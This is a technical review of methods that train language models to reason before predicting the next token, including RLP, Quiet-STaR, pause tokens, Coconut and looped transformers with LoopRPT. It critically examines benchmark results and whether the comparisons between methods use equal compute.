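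Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that RLP doesn't need to preselect high-entropy tokens, because its graded reward is informative at any position. RLP rewards one random token per document, which includes tokens the model confidently mispredicts and an entropy filter would drop. It also needs no proxy model. But many of its thoughts are generated at positions where thinking can't help.

RLP's training rule makes those places fairly harmless. After "the person is run-", all 16 thoughts leave the probability of "ing" almost unchanged, so their rewards are nearly equal and the update is tiny. If RLP divided the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, differences of a thousandth would produce updates as large as differences of one would. Surnames are noisier because a thought can favour the right name by chance and get a high reward, but this should average out over many documents.

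Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained RLP and RPT on the same data with the same number of rewarded tokens. RLP scored about 7 points higher on average across their maths and science tests. This shows that random positions are not a serious disadvantage, but not that they are better than high-entropy ones, because the two methods also use different rewards.

Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, changed only the selection rule. They trained *fast-weight* models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. At each chosen position, the model continues the text for a few tokens without generating a thought first. The reward is the similarity between the hidden states of that continuation and those of the real one.

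To choose positions, the method first averages each token's entropy with that of its neighbours, so that one odd word doesn't dominate. It then cuts the text into equal chunks and draws one position from each, favouring those with high entropy. If a chunk had only three positions, with smoothed entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2, the method would draw them 14%, 23% and 63% of the time. The table shows average scores on 12 tasks with long documents.

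| Positions chosen | LaCT, 760 million parameters | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Uniformly at random | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Highest entropy | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Lowest entropy | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| At random, weighted by entropy | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Choosing the lowest-entropy positions worked at least as well as choosing the highest, which suggests that entropy is a poor guide to where training helps. Hwang and colleagues conclude that training works best on a mixture of certain and uncertain regions. The gaps between the selection rules are small, and choosing positions uniformly at random already brings more than half of the gain on both models. These models only continue text, though, so the choice of position might matter more for a method that writes out reasoning.

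### What good selection would save

Choosing positions at random is a reasonable way to train, because what the model learns at some positions can carry over to others. It doesn't help the finished model decide where to think when reading a text. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens, each thought is 16 tokens long, and thinking adds 0.5 *nats* (the unit of log-likelihood when using natural logarithms) to each of 100 tokens and nothing to the other 900. A gain of 0.5 nats makes a token about 1.65 times as likely.

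| Where the model thinks | Thoughts | Thought tokens | Total gain in nats | Gain per 1,000 thought tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1,000 | 16,000 | 50 | 3.1 |
| On the 100 useful tokens only | 100 | 1,600 | 50 | 31.3 |
| On 100 random tokens | 100 | 1,600 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Where an imperfect gate predicts a gain | 170 | 2,720 | 40 | 14.7 |

Thinking at every token wastes 90% of the thought tokens. It also makes the average gain look negligible, at 0.05 nats per token, although a tenth of the tokens improve a great deal. Choosing tokens at random uses fewer thought tokens but gains no more from each one. The imperfect gate selects 80 of the 100 useful tokens and wrongly selects 90 of the others, but it still gains almost five times as much per thought token as thinking at every token.

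Quiet-STaR belongs in the first row because its mixing head weighs a thought only after the model has generated it, which saves no computation. Zelikman and colleagues suggest putting a gate before the thought. The gate would predict the weight from the model's ordinary pass over the text, and the model would generate a thought only where the predicted weight exceeded a threshold. Their parallel sampling method could support this by keeping only the chosen positions in the attention mask, although the code would also have to adjust the transformer's position information.

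Such a gate would be harder to train than the mixing head, because it has to decide before the thought is generated, using only the text and what the model computes from it. In the proof, a thought that contains "one of k and k + 1 is even" is fairly obviously useful once it has been written. Training could also get stuck, because a gate that stops opening at some kind of position gets no further evidence about whether thinking would have helped there. The mixing head has a similar problem when it learns to ignore thoughts too early.

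### Predicting a gain before thinking

A model's hidden states contain some of the information such a gate would need. Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small and a large model from the same family, such as LLaMA with 7 and 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after both had been trained. They counted the small model's uncertainty about a token as epistemic when the large model was nearly certain. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the small model's hidden state, to pick out these tokens without access to the large model.

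The researchers trained separate linear probes for tokens within narrow bands of the small model's entropy, so that the probes couldn't simply read off that entropy. They also balanced the data so that the preceding word didn't indicate whether a token was knowable. The probes reached an *AUC* above 0.9. This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen knowable token higher than a randomly chosen unknowable one, and guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other material, such as computer code. The probes could therefore often distinguish tokens that entropy alone can't. However, the researchers left ambiguous cases out of this version of the test, which makes it easier than deciding at every token of a real document.

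They also tried a method that needs no large model or training. They put one of the small model's guesses into the context, followed by a second copy of the text, and checked whether the model then repeated the guess with confidence. A model that lacks a fact tends to adopt the one it has just seen, whereas a model facing an open choice should stay unsure. This method worked better than chance.

Thinking can't always help with a knowable token, though. Many of the tokens that the large model was certain about and the small one wasn't were dates, people and technical terms. A model that never learned the date of a treaty can't derive it in a 16-token thought, so a gate built on these probes would waste thoughts on missing facts. Training the gate on the measured gain from thoughts would fix that, but it would require first generating thoughts at many positions where they don't help.

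Later methods include parts of such a gate. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a small network that takes the hidden state before each step as input and compares its output with a threshold, much as Zelikman and colleagues suggested. The network is trained on labelled reasoning steps, not ordinary documents, and it chooses only between writing a step in words and computing it silently, so it has no option to skip extra thought. PretrainZero learns from ordinary text which spans to practise on. It gets no reward for a span that no guess recovers, which discourages it from choosing arbitrary tokens like surnames. But it chooses spans using the text that comes after them, so it can't act as a gate for a model that is predicting what comes next.

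Another approach is to make each thought take so little compute that choosing where to think matters less. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) places a fixed number of extra positions after every token, and the model passes its hidden state through them without producing any words. One extra position per token would add 1,000 steps to the page in the example, fewer than the 1,600 that written thoughts would add even with a perfect gate.

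## Can the extra thinking happen without words?

A written thought adds computation, and it also carries an intermediate result from the end of one run of the network to the start of the next. When a model works out that k or k + 1 is even, the last layer outputs that conclusion as words, which the first layer then takes as input. At each layer, attention lets a later run use what earlier runs computed, but only up to the layer below. A result from the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only as a token.

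Each word of a written thought carries far less information than the hidden state behind it can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 32,768 bits. No model uses all of that capacity, but reducing the state to one word clearly discards most of what the network computed. Sampling a word also blocks the gradient, which is why Quiet-STaR needs REINFORCE.

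Some researchers have therefore kept the extra computation but dropped the words. They add blank tokens, feed the hidden state back in as input, or run the same layers several times.

### Pause tokens

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, added one token to the vocabulary, a "pause" whose embedding the model learns. They append copies of it to a question, for example 10, ignore the model's predictions until it has processed the last copy, and then read the answer. If the question has 100 tokens, each layer computes 110 vectors before the answer starts instead of 100.

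Ordinary web text doesn't mark where a question ends and an answer begins, so for pretraining they inserted pauses at random positions, equal in number to 10% of the sequence length. They left the pauses out of the loss, so the model never had to predict one. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The pauses counted towards that total, so the models with pauses learned from 10% less real text.

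They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with and without pauses after the question. The table shows scores in percent for the larger model, using whichever of 10 or 50 pauses worked better. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and Natural Questions tests recall of facts.

| Test | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
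| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |

The model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the standard model on eight of the nine tasks. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning did little. The score on CommonsenseQA rose by 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation between runs (nearly 3 points), and the score on GSM8K fell. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining trains a model to answer quickly, and that this is hard to undo.

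The trained model also comes to depend on its pauses. When the researchers removed them at test time, performance dropped drastically. The smaller model improved on only six tasks and did not show the large SQuAD gain, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to use the extra positions.

Zelikman and colleagues treat a pause as a restricted form of Quiet-STaR in which one blank token is the whole thought. They compare their 10.9-point gain on CommonsenseQA with the rise from 26.9% to 28.8% when pauses are added only after pretraining. They also note that these late pauses hurt performance on GSM8K, and they conclude that reasoning in language helps much more. Late pauses are the right counterpart, since Quiet-STaR also starts from a pretrained model. The comparison is otherwise loose, because Quiet-STaR used Mistral 7B, which is several times larger than the model tested with pauses, got no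 training on the test tasks, and thought before every token. Pretraining with pauses gained 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA, much closer to Quiet-STaR's gain, but only 1 point on GSM8K.

### What blank tokens can compute

The network processes ten pauses in parallel. None of them can use a result that another reached in the last layer, so they make the computation wider but no deeper. Goyal and colleagues estimate that ten written tokens in a 24-layer model allow roughly 240 sequential steps, while ten pauses allow only 24.

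Wider computation helps when a task splits into many independent parts. Goyal and colleagues prove that for some tasks with more separate calculations than input tokens, a two-layer transformer with enough parameters succeeds only if it has pauses. Checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero should benefit, because each triple can be checked separately. Multiplying a long list of group elements in order, the problem He and colleagues used, should not benefit.

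Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained transformers to use rows of dots in place of a written chain of reasoning. Dots worked well on highly parallel problems, but the models needed the right training to use them. In one experiment, the training data mixed dot sequences with written chains whose steps adapted to each problem. On inputs of length 12 and 14, the models with dots did no better than the baseline. At length 10, one run passed 95% accuracy, but it still reached 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

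Larger models may not need this training. Goyal and colleagues found no benefit from adding plain dots to a standard model at test time, but their largest model had about a billion parameters. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), frontier-scale models carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", and the positions of these tokens hold intermediate values that affect the answer.

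### Feeding the hidden state back in

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut, a method that feeds the last layer's hidden state back to the first layer as the next input, without turning it into words. They call each of these states a *continuous thought*. After a fixed number of them, the model goes back to writing words.

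They train it on questions with written solutions and remove the solution one step at a time. For the GSM8K question about Janet's ducks, the stages would look like this, with two continuous thoughts for each removed step:

| Stage | What comes after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18; answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18; answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts; 9 × 2 = 18; answer |
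| 3 | 6 thoughts; answer |

The loss covers only the words that remain, so a continuous thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what follows. Quiet-STaR also trains its thoughts to help predict later text, but continuous thoughts aren't sampled, so the next-token loss can train them directly.

The researchers started from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They tested it on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote, in which the model has to find a path through statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". The table shows accuracy in percent.

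| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Staged removal, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Staged removal, pause tokens in their place | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Staged removal, continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Continuous thoughts without stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

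On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by almost 20 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from the training schedule. A model that went through the same stages with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%. Hao and colleagues present the gain as an advantage of thinking in hidden states, though they concede that computing capacity may not be what limits the model on these puzzles.

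GSM8K gives better evidence. Continuous thoughts score 10 points higher than pause tokens trained in the same stages, so feeding the hidden state back seems to help. They score 8.8 points lower than written reasoning, but the model generates about 8 tokens per question instead of 25, counting each thought as a token.

Hao and colleagues also looked for signs that a continuous thought can represent several options at once. They interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, after the first thought, "lempus" was the most probable of four candidates, at 0.33. After the second thought, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, and the path to it runs through a different first candidate, "grimpus". A model that writes its reasoning would have had to name one candidate at the first step and continue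 from there.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) argues that Coconut's continuous thoughts do little reasoning. Disturbing them had little effect on what the model did next, which suggests that they are mostly placeholders and that some of the gains come from shortcuts in the data. This fits the ProsQA figures but is harder to reconcile with GSM8K, where accuracy fell 10 points when pause tokens replaced the thoughts.

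Coconut can't yet learn its wordless thoughts from scratch; without staged training, it did no better than a model trained on answers alone. CODI, a later method that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines alongside Coconut, also starts from words, training a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. Neither method learns from ordinary documents, and Hao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

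### Running the same layers again

A looped model can learn from ordinary documents. It sends the text through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token, so that each loop starts from the hidden states of the last:

hidden state after loop k + 1 = block(hidden state after loop k, text)

Looping adds depth without adding parameters. All positions in a document go through the loops together, so ordinary next-token training works without thoughts, questions or a special corpus.

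Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one such model at scale. They report that using more computation at test time greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks, and that how quickly the hidden state settled depended on the text. They describe the model as a proof of concept.

The number of loops can be a fixed setting, or the model can decide for each token. Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, uses a small gate that outputs a probability of stopping after each loop, up to a maximum of four. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three loops:

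| Loop | Chance of stopping exactly here | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | the remaining 0.25 | 1.00 |

The model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after loop 3, and with 0.8, it uses all four loops.

*LoopRPT* lists Ouro's scores beside those of ordinary models. Ouro loops four times through its 1.4 billion parameters, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters is a fairer comparison than a model of Ouro's own size. Ouro scores higher on the math test GSM8K (78.2% against 72.9%) and lower on the knowledge test MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). Extra loops would plausibly help with reasoning more than with storing facts, but the two models were also trained on different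 data, which could explain the difference.

More loops don't always help. On hard tokens from the OmniMATH competition problems, the smaller Ouro predicts the next token correctly 33.8% of the time with four loops and 33.9% when the gate stops it early. When the researchers forced the models to keep looping, accuracy on medium and hard tokens sometimes fell. Training had not required each loop to improve on the one before.

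### Rewarding each loop

LoopRPT aims to make every loop count. Despite its name, its reward is closer to RLP's than to the right-or-wrong reward RPT gives written thoughts. It picks the 20% of tokens in each example with the highest entropy and computes a reward for stopping after loop k:

R(k) = log p(true token after loop k) − log p̄(true token) − λ · (k − k̄)

The bars mark values from a slowly updated copy of the model, as in RLP. k̄ is the loop where the copy would stop, and p̄ is the probability it gives the true token at that loop. The last term penalizes time. λ is between 0.02 and 0.03 and is larger for tokens that are easy for the copy.

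Suppose the copy stops after loop 3 with a probability of 0.30 for the true token, and λ is 0.02:

| Loop | Probability of the true token | Gain over the copy | Charge for time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −1.10 | −0.04 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.32 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.322 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The fourth loop improves the prediction slightly, but not enough to justify running it. At these settings, another loop is justified only if it raises the probability of the true token by about 2% or 3% in relative terms.

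This reward is awkward to use in a policy gradient because a looped model samples nothing between loops. Written thoughts at the same position differ because the model samples their words, but eight runs of a looped model on the same text produce identical hidden states, and only the stopping point can be sampled. Tang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the hidden state at each loop. They run each selected token eight times, sample a stopping point for each run, and compare the rewards within the group, as in GRPO.

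So the reinforcement learning mostly teaches the model when to stop. The model learns what to compute in the loops mainly from a second loss, which applies ordinary next-token training after every loop. This loss gives more weight to loops where the model is likely to stop and to those that earn high rewards. Experiments on the smaller model support this division. Removing both the second loss and a smaller term that keeps the stopping points varied lowered accuracy on hard tokens from 34.8% to 33.8%. Removing the noise left accuracy at 34.8% but raised the average number of loops from 3.07 to 3.29.

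As in RLP, the slow copy's log-likelihood cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. Tang and colleagues report that training collapsed without the copy, and they attribute this to the loss of a stable reference. But that test also removed a penalty that keeps the model close to the copy. If the code follows the printed formulas, losing the copy's log-likelihood as a baseline can't have caused the collapse.

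The next table shows accuracy in percent after training on OmniMATH. The comparison models had the same number of steps of plain next-token training.

| Model | Hard tokens | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, as released | 33.91 | 78.17 | 20.60 |
| Continued pretraining | 34.29 | 77.63 | 29.40 |
| LoopRPT | 34.82 | 78.92 | 37.00 |
| Ouro 2.6B, as released | 34.35 | 81.76 | 43.00 |
| Continued pretraining | 35.21 | 82.41 | 43.20 |
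| LoopRPT | 37.24 | 85.36 | 43.50 |

The larger model gained more, except on MATH500. It also got faster, using 2.28 loops per hard token instead of 3.51. For the smaller model, LoopRPT beats continued pretraining by about half a point on hard tokens and 1.3 points on GSM8K.

The 16-point jump on MATH500 looks unreliable. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of a larger test set. The released 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 71.74% on the full set but only 20.60% on the subset, which suggests a problem with answer format or scoring that LoopRPT may have partly fixed. On the full set, LoopRPT gained 4.5 points.

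The most relevant result for thinking without words is on GSM8K with direct answers and no worked examples, where LoopRPT raised the smaller model from 29.9% to 43.5% and the larger one from 41.3% to 67.3%. Both final scores are far above 17.7%, the best direct-answer score in any Quiet-STaR experiment, though Ouro already scored well above that before LoopRPT. Tang and colleagues didn't test continued pretraining in this setting, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the reward.

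The LoopRPT comparisons are described as compute-matched, but the runs match only in number of steps. A LoopRPT run took about two hours for the small model and four for the large one, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 hours for continued pretraining. The researchers also tried standard GRPO with rewards on the model's written output. GSM8K accuracy fell to 4% and 7%, which they attribute to the difficulty of determining which loop deserves credit for a correct answer. Better tuning might have improved these results.

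One LoopRPT run trained on competition maths, and a second trained on 100,000 examples of worked reasoning in maths, code and science. The smaller model's GSM8K scores were nearly the same, at 78.9% and 79.0%. Nobody has yet reported applying LoopRPT to ordinary web pages.

### What the words were worth

The table compares these methods with written thoughts for n extra steps of thinking. The row on context is based on *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on another looped design.

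| | Written thoughts | Pause tokens | Continuous thoughts | Looped layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What returns to the early layers | A word | Nothing | A hidden state | A hidden state |
| Training signal for the thinking | Policy gradient, if the model writes its own thoughts | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient, plus a policy gradient for stopping in LoopRPT |
| Runs needed in training | One per thought token | One, on longer text | n + 1, one after another | One, with n passes through the shared layers |
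| Effect on context length | Grows with each token | Grows with each pause | Grows with each thought | None |
| What the output shows | The text of the thought | Identical blank tokens | Nothing | Nothing |

Coconut has an unbroken gradient, but it still failed to learn useful thoughts without written solutions to start from. Its thoughts also have to be computed one after another during training, which makes it hard to scale. Pauses and loops process all positions of a document together, so they fit the way developers already pretrain models.

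Pauses also take little computation. Goyal and colleagues estimate that adding 10 of them to a 100-token prompt takes about as much computation as two extra layers in their 24-layer model. The pauses run in parallel, so the user hardly waits longer. Loops, by contrast, must run one after another, and they repeat at every token the model writes. By stopping early, LoopRPT cut the time per token by 22% on the smaller Ouro and 39.5% on the larger one with a context of 4,096 tokens.

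None of the wordless methods reveals the extra computation in the output, but someone with access to the hidden states can recover part of it. When Hao and colleagues converted the first continuous thought of a maths problem into its most likely tokens, they often found intermediate values from the calculation. *Reading Between the Dots* describes an automatic procedure that does something similar for dots. A looped model can give a prediction after every loop, which shows when the prediction changes but not why. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* found that Coconut's continuous thoughts lie far from the embeddings of any real words, so translating them into tokens may lose much of their content.

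## Do the gains survive an equal compute budget?

Tang and colleagues compared LoopRPT with continued pretraining for the same number of steps, although each LoopRPT step took about twice as long. The difference in computation is much larger for methods that write their thoughts in words. If one of them generates 30 tokens for every token it reads and then beats ordinary training, the extra computation may explain the win, and ordinary training might have improved more with the same amount.

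Researchers can equalise a comparison in three ways, and each measures something different:

- *The same documents.* Both models train on the same text, whatever the thoughts cost. This measures how much a method gets out of limited text.
- *The same training computation.* The ordinary model gets more text, or more passes over it, until both runs have used equal amounts, with generated thoughts included. This measures whether thinking is a good use of a training budget.
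- *The same computation at inference.* Both finished models get the same allowance of tokens per answer. This separates a model that reasons better from one that only works for longer.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimate that, for a model with N parameters, generating one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations and training on one takes about 6N, because training also requires computing gradients.

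### What each method spends

In Quiet-STaR, a 12-token thought takes up 14 tokens because the algorithm adds a start and an end marker. Two thoughts at each of 256 positions therefore add 256 × 2 × 14 = 7,168 tokens, or 28 per document token. Scoring four true tokens ahead places three more tokens after each thought, which raises the number per document token to 34.

RLP and RPT use their tokens at far fewer positions. The table gives upper limits for both because their thoughts can stop early. The Quiet-STaR total assumes 100 steps, as in Huang and colleagues' re-run.

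| | Quiet-STaR | RLP | RPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts per position | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Tokens per thought | 14 | up to 2,048 | up to 8,192 |
| Thought tokens per rewarded position | 28 | up to 32,768 | up to 65,536 |
| Thought tokens in a whole run | 5.7 million | up to 3.4 billion | up to 16.8 billion |

RLP uses about as much compute per token of text as Quiet-STaR. Its 200-step runs process about 1,660 tokens of text for each token they reward, so even full-length thoughts add only 20 thought tokens per token of text.

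### Quiet-STaR's adjusted curves

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge the "substantial overhead" of their method. In an appendix, they plot their accuracy curves for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA against computation instead of training steps. They write in the text that they normalised by the thought and talk tokens used in training, but in the caption that they used the number of inference calls. The two counts can differ because one call can simultaneously extend several thoughts at the same position.

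The adjustment is useful for comparing long thoughts with short ones, because a training step with 16-token thoughts takes more compute than one with 8-token thoughts. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. Neither count separates generating a token from training on it, although training takes three times as many operations. The adjusted results appear only as curves, so the paper gives no number for the gain at an equal budget.

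To match the re-run's compute, a baseline would need to train on about 29 times as much text, or roughly 6 million tokens instead of 204,800. That is a tiny amount of training for a 7-billion-parameter model, but Huang and colleagues didn't run such a baseline.

Matching inference compute would be less favorable to Quiet-STaR. In the test where models wrote out their working, a vote over eight solutions decided each model's answer. An 8-token thought and its two markers add ten tokens to every token of output, so the ordinary model could have written 88 solutions with the same number of tokens. The extra solutions might not have closed the gap, but nobody tested this. The model from the last stage of Fast Quiet-STaR avoids the problem because it writes no thoughts, but it had extra training that the released Mistral 7B didn't.

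### RLP against more ordinary training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the most serious attempt at a compute-matched comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLP on 170 million tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink and compared it with continued pretraining on either the same 170 million tokens or 6 billion tokens from the same source. The table shows average accuracy in percent. I calculated the number of updates for continued pretraining from its batch size of 6 million tokens.

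| Training | Updates | Maths | Science | Science, sampled answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.96 | 34.50 | 32.11 | 34.19 |
| Continued pretraining, 170 million tokens | about 28 | 37.11 | 35.76 | 32.15 | 35.01 |
| Continued pretraining, 6 billion tokens | about 1,000 | 43.90 | 37.74 | 32.47 | 38.04 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 200 | 49.76 | 42.54 | 37.78 | 43.36 |

The larger budget narrowed RLP's lead over continued pretraining from 8.4 points to 5.3, so most of the advantage survived.

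The paper reports this lead inconsistently. The like-for-like figure is 5.3 points. A passage on training time gives 7.76 points, but its baseline score of 35.60% comes from a model trained on 1 billion tokens of general text. Another passage compares 42.13% for RLP on web pages with 38.04% for continued pretraining on CrossThink.

CrossThink also isn't ordinary text, because it consists of questions and answers with explicit reasoning, which developers normally save for later training. On the general pretraining mixture, the team matched only the number of tokens. With 1 billion tokens each, RLP scored 40.90% and continued pretraining scored 35.60%. At the token ratio from the CrossThink test, a compute-matched baseline would need about 35 billion tokens.

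Running RLP on more tokens didn't produce a better model either. The run on 1 billion tokens scored below all six runs on 170 million, which ranged from 41.43% to 43.36% depending on the text. Continued pretraining, however, was still improving between 170 million and 6 billion tokens. RLP's lead might therefore shrink at a larger budget, but this is only a hint because the texts differ.

### Where the 6 billion comes from

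The formula for the matched budget is

tokens = (thoughts per document × sequence length × batch size × steps) + tokens read

The stated settings and a sequence length of 2,048 give 16 × 2,048 × 512 × 200 = 3.36 billion. Adding 170 million brings the total to about 3.5 billion. Reaching 6 billion requires a sequence length of about 3,560. An average document of 1,660 tokens plus a full-length thought of 2,048 comes to 3,708, which gives 6.2 billion. The team therefore probably counted the document again for each of its 16 thoughts.

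The 6-billion-token baseline is a reasonable estimate of RLP's compute, but it isn't the rigorous upper bound that Hatamizadeh and colleagues call it. They count a generated token as if it were a trained one, which overstates the compute for generation threefold, but RLP also trains on its thoughts. A thought token takes 2N operations to generate and another 6N to train on, or 8N in total. If every thought ran to the limit and every update reread the document, the run would take as much compute as ordinary training on about 7.2 billion tokens. With thoughts averaging 500 tokens, the figure would be about 3.8 billion.

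The actual thoughts were probably much shorter than the 2,048-token limit. In a timing test on 32 processors, an RLP step took 12.5 seconds and a supervised training step with the same batch size took 5.5. If all 16 thoughts for each of the 512 documents had reached the limit, each processor would have had to generate about 42,000 tokens per second and train on them in the same time. The one thought the paper prints, for a news item about a Christmas ornament competition, is about 40 words long. If most thoughts were that short, the 6-billion-token baseline used more computation than RLP, and RLP's lead is more impressive than it looks.

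In the Nemotron 12B comparison, ordinary training had an even larger compute advantage. The baseline trained on 200 billion more tokens, while RLP trained on 250 million, which by the same conversion would take about as much compute as ordinary training on 9 billion. Extra compute therefore can't explain RLP's 18.5-point lead on that model.

### RLP against RPT

The same team also trained Qwen3-1.7B with both RLP and RPT, under two kinds of matching.

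| Matching | Training text | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Token-matched" | OmniMATH | 41.69 | 43.35 |
| "FLOP-matched" | Nemotron-CrossThink | 35.68 | 42.86 |

The "FLOP-matched" row matches the number of document tokens that receive a reward, not the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The compute needed for each reward depends on how many thoughts the method samples and how long they are, and the paper doesn't give those figures for its RPT run. In the first row, both methods read the same text, but RPT rewarded many more positions in it, so RPT probably used more compute and still did worse by 1.7 points. The team also left out the compute used by the small model that selects RPT's positions, which again favours RPT.

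For the second row, the main text reports a relative improvement of 20.12% and the appendix reports 16.23%, citing the same results. Only 20.12% follows from the printed scores, since 42.86 divided by 35.68 is 1.201. The two rows also use different averages. The first row uses the mean of the maths and science averages, while the second matches a mean over seven separate tests. Computed the same way as the first row, the second would read 35.52 and 42.36, which barely changes the result.

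A larger concern is that RLP's developers ran both methods. Dong and colleagues developed RPT on a much larger model that could already reason, so a 1.7-billion-parameter base model is a hard setting for it. The result is good evidence that RLP works better on small base models, but not that it would beat RPT on the kind of model RPT was designed for.

### What else could explain the gains

Even with equal training budgets, the finished models may use different amounts of compute per answer. RLP's scores depend heavily on the length of the thoughts it trains a model to generate. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't report how long the trained and comparison models' answers were.

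*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, checks for this by stopping the model after a fixed number of thinking tokens and making it answer. On MATH500, the full-precision Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% with 1,000 thinking tokens and 90.0% with 16,000, so longer thinking alone added about 16 points. The paper also compares two heavily compressed versions of the model. Without forced answers, one scored 39.0% and the other 27.8%. With forced answers, they stayed within about two points of each other at every budget, because the first version's lead had come from finishing more of its answers. The same check on RLP's models would show how much of the 5.3 points comes from better reasoning.

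RLP may also have taught the model to use a format. It always trains with a prompt that asks for a thought, which continued pretraining never includes. The Nemotron results suggest that learning the format matters a lot. After 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% on MMLU-Pro. The version trained with RLP scored 53.1%, and the version without RLP reached 61.8% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model evidently had most of the knowledge already and needed training to turn it into an answer. The supervised stage of RLPT had a similar effect on its own.

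After that later training, the RLP version of Nemotron scored higher on science than the comparison model (64.5% to 58.9%) when the models picked the most likely token at each step, but lower (64.8% to 66.9%) when they sampled tokens. A gain in reasoning ability shouldn't become a loss when only the decoding method changes.

The baselines may have been undertrained as well. Continued pretraining on 170 million tokens made about 28 updates, with a learning rate that started no higher than one millionth and fell to a tenth of that. RLP made 200 updates at a constant one millionth. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the baseline could hardly change, and its score rose by only 0.8 points. This objection is weaker for the 6-billion-token baseline, which made about 1,000 updates, but the team doesn't report trying other learning rates for it. They did test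 a longer context for continued pretraining on general text, but it lowered the overall score from 32.90% to 30.83%, so they kept the shorter one.

The choice of text affected the baseline too. Continued pretraining scored higher in maths with 1 billion general tokens (45.34%) than with 6 billion CrossThink tokens (43.90%), but 5.6 points lower in science. A mixture of the two might have beaten both.

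Finally, the compute-matched test used only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and Quiet-STaR's adjusted curves come only from Mistral 7B. The drop in Qwen3's MMLU score suggests that it may respond unusually badly to further pretraining.

### The cost of another model's thoughts

When a separate generator writes the thoughts in advance, its compute should count toward the budget. In Wang and colleagues' largest experiment, roughly two thirds of one model's 100 billion training tokens were thoughts written by Qwen3-8B, a generator the same size as the model. The generator read about 33 billion tokens and wrote about 67 billion, at 2N operations each, while the student trained on 100 billion at 6N each. Generation therefore added about a third to the compute, and a compute-matched baseline would have trained on about 133 billion tokens of ordinary text. The extra text probably wouldn't have closed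 a gap of 31 points on GSM8K. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same calculation for Ruan and colleagues' experiment, because the company hasn't published the size of the generator, GPT-4o-mini.

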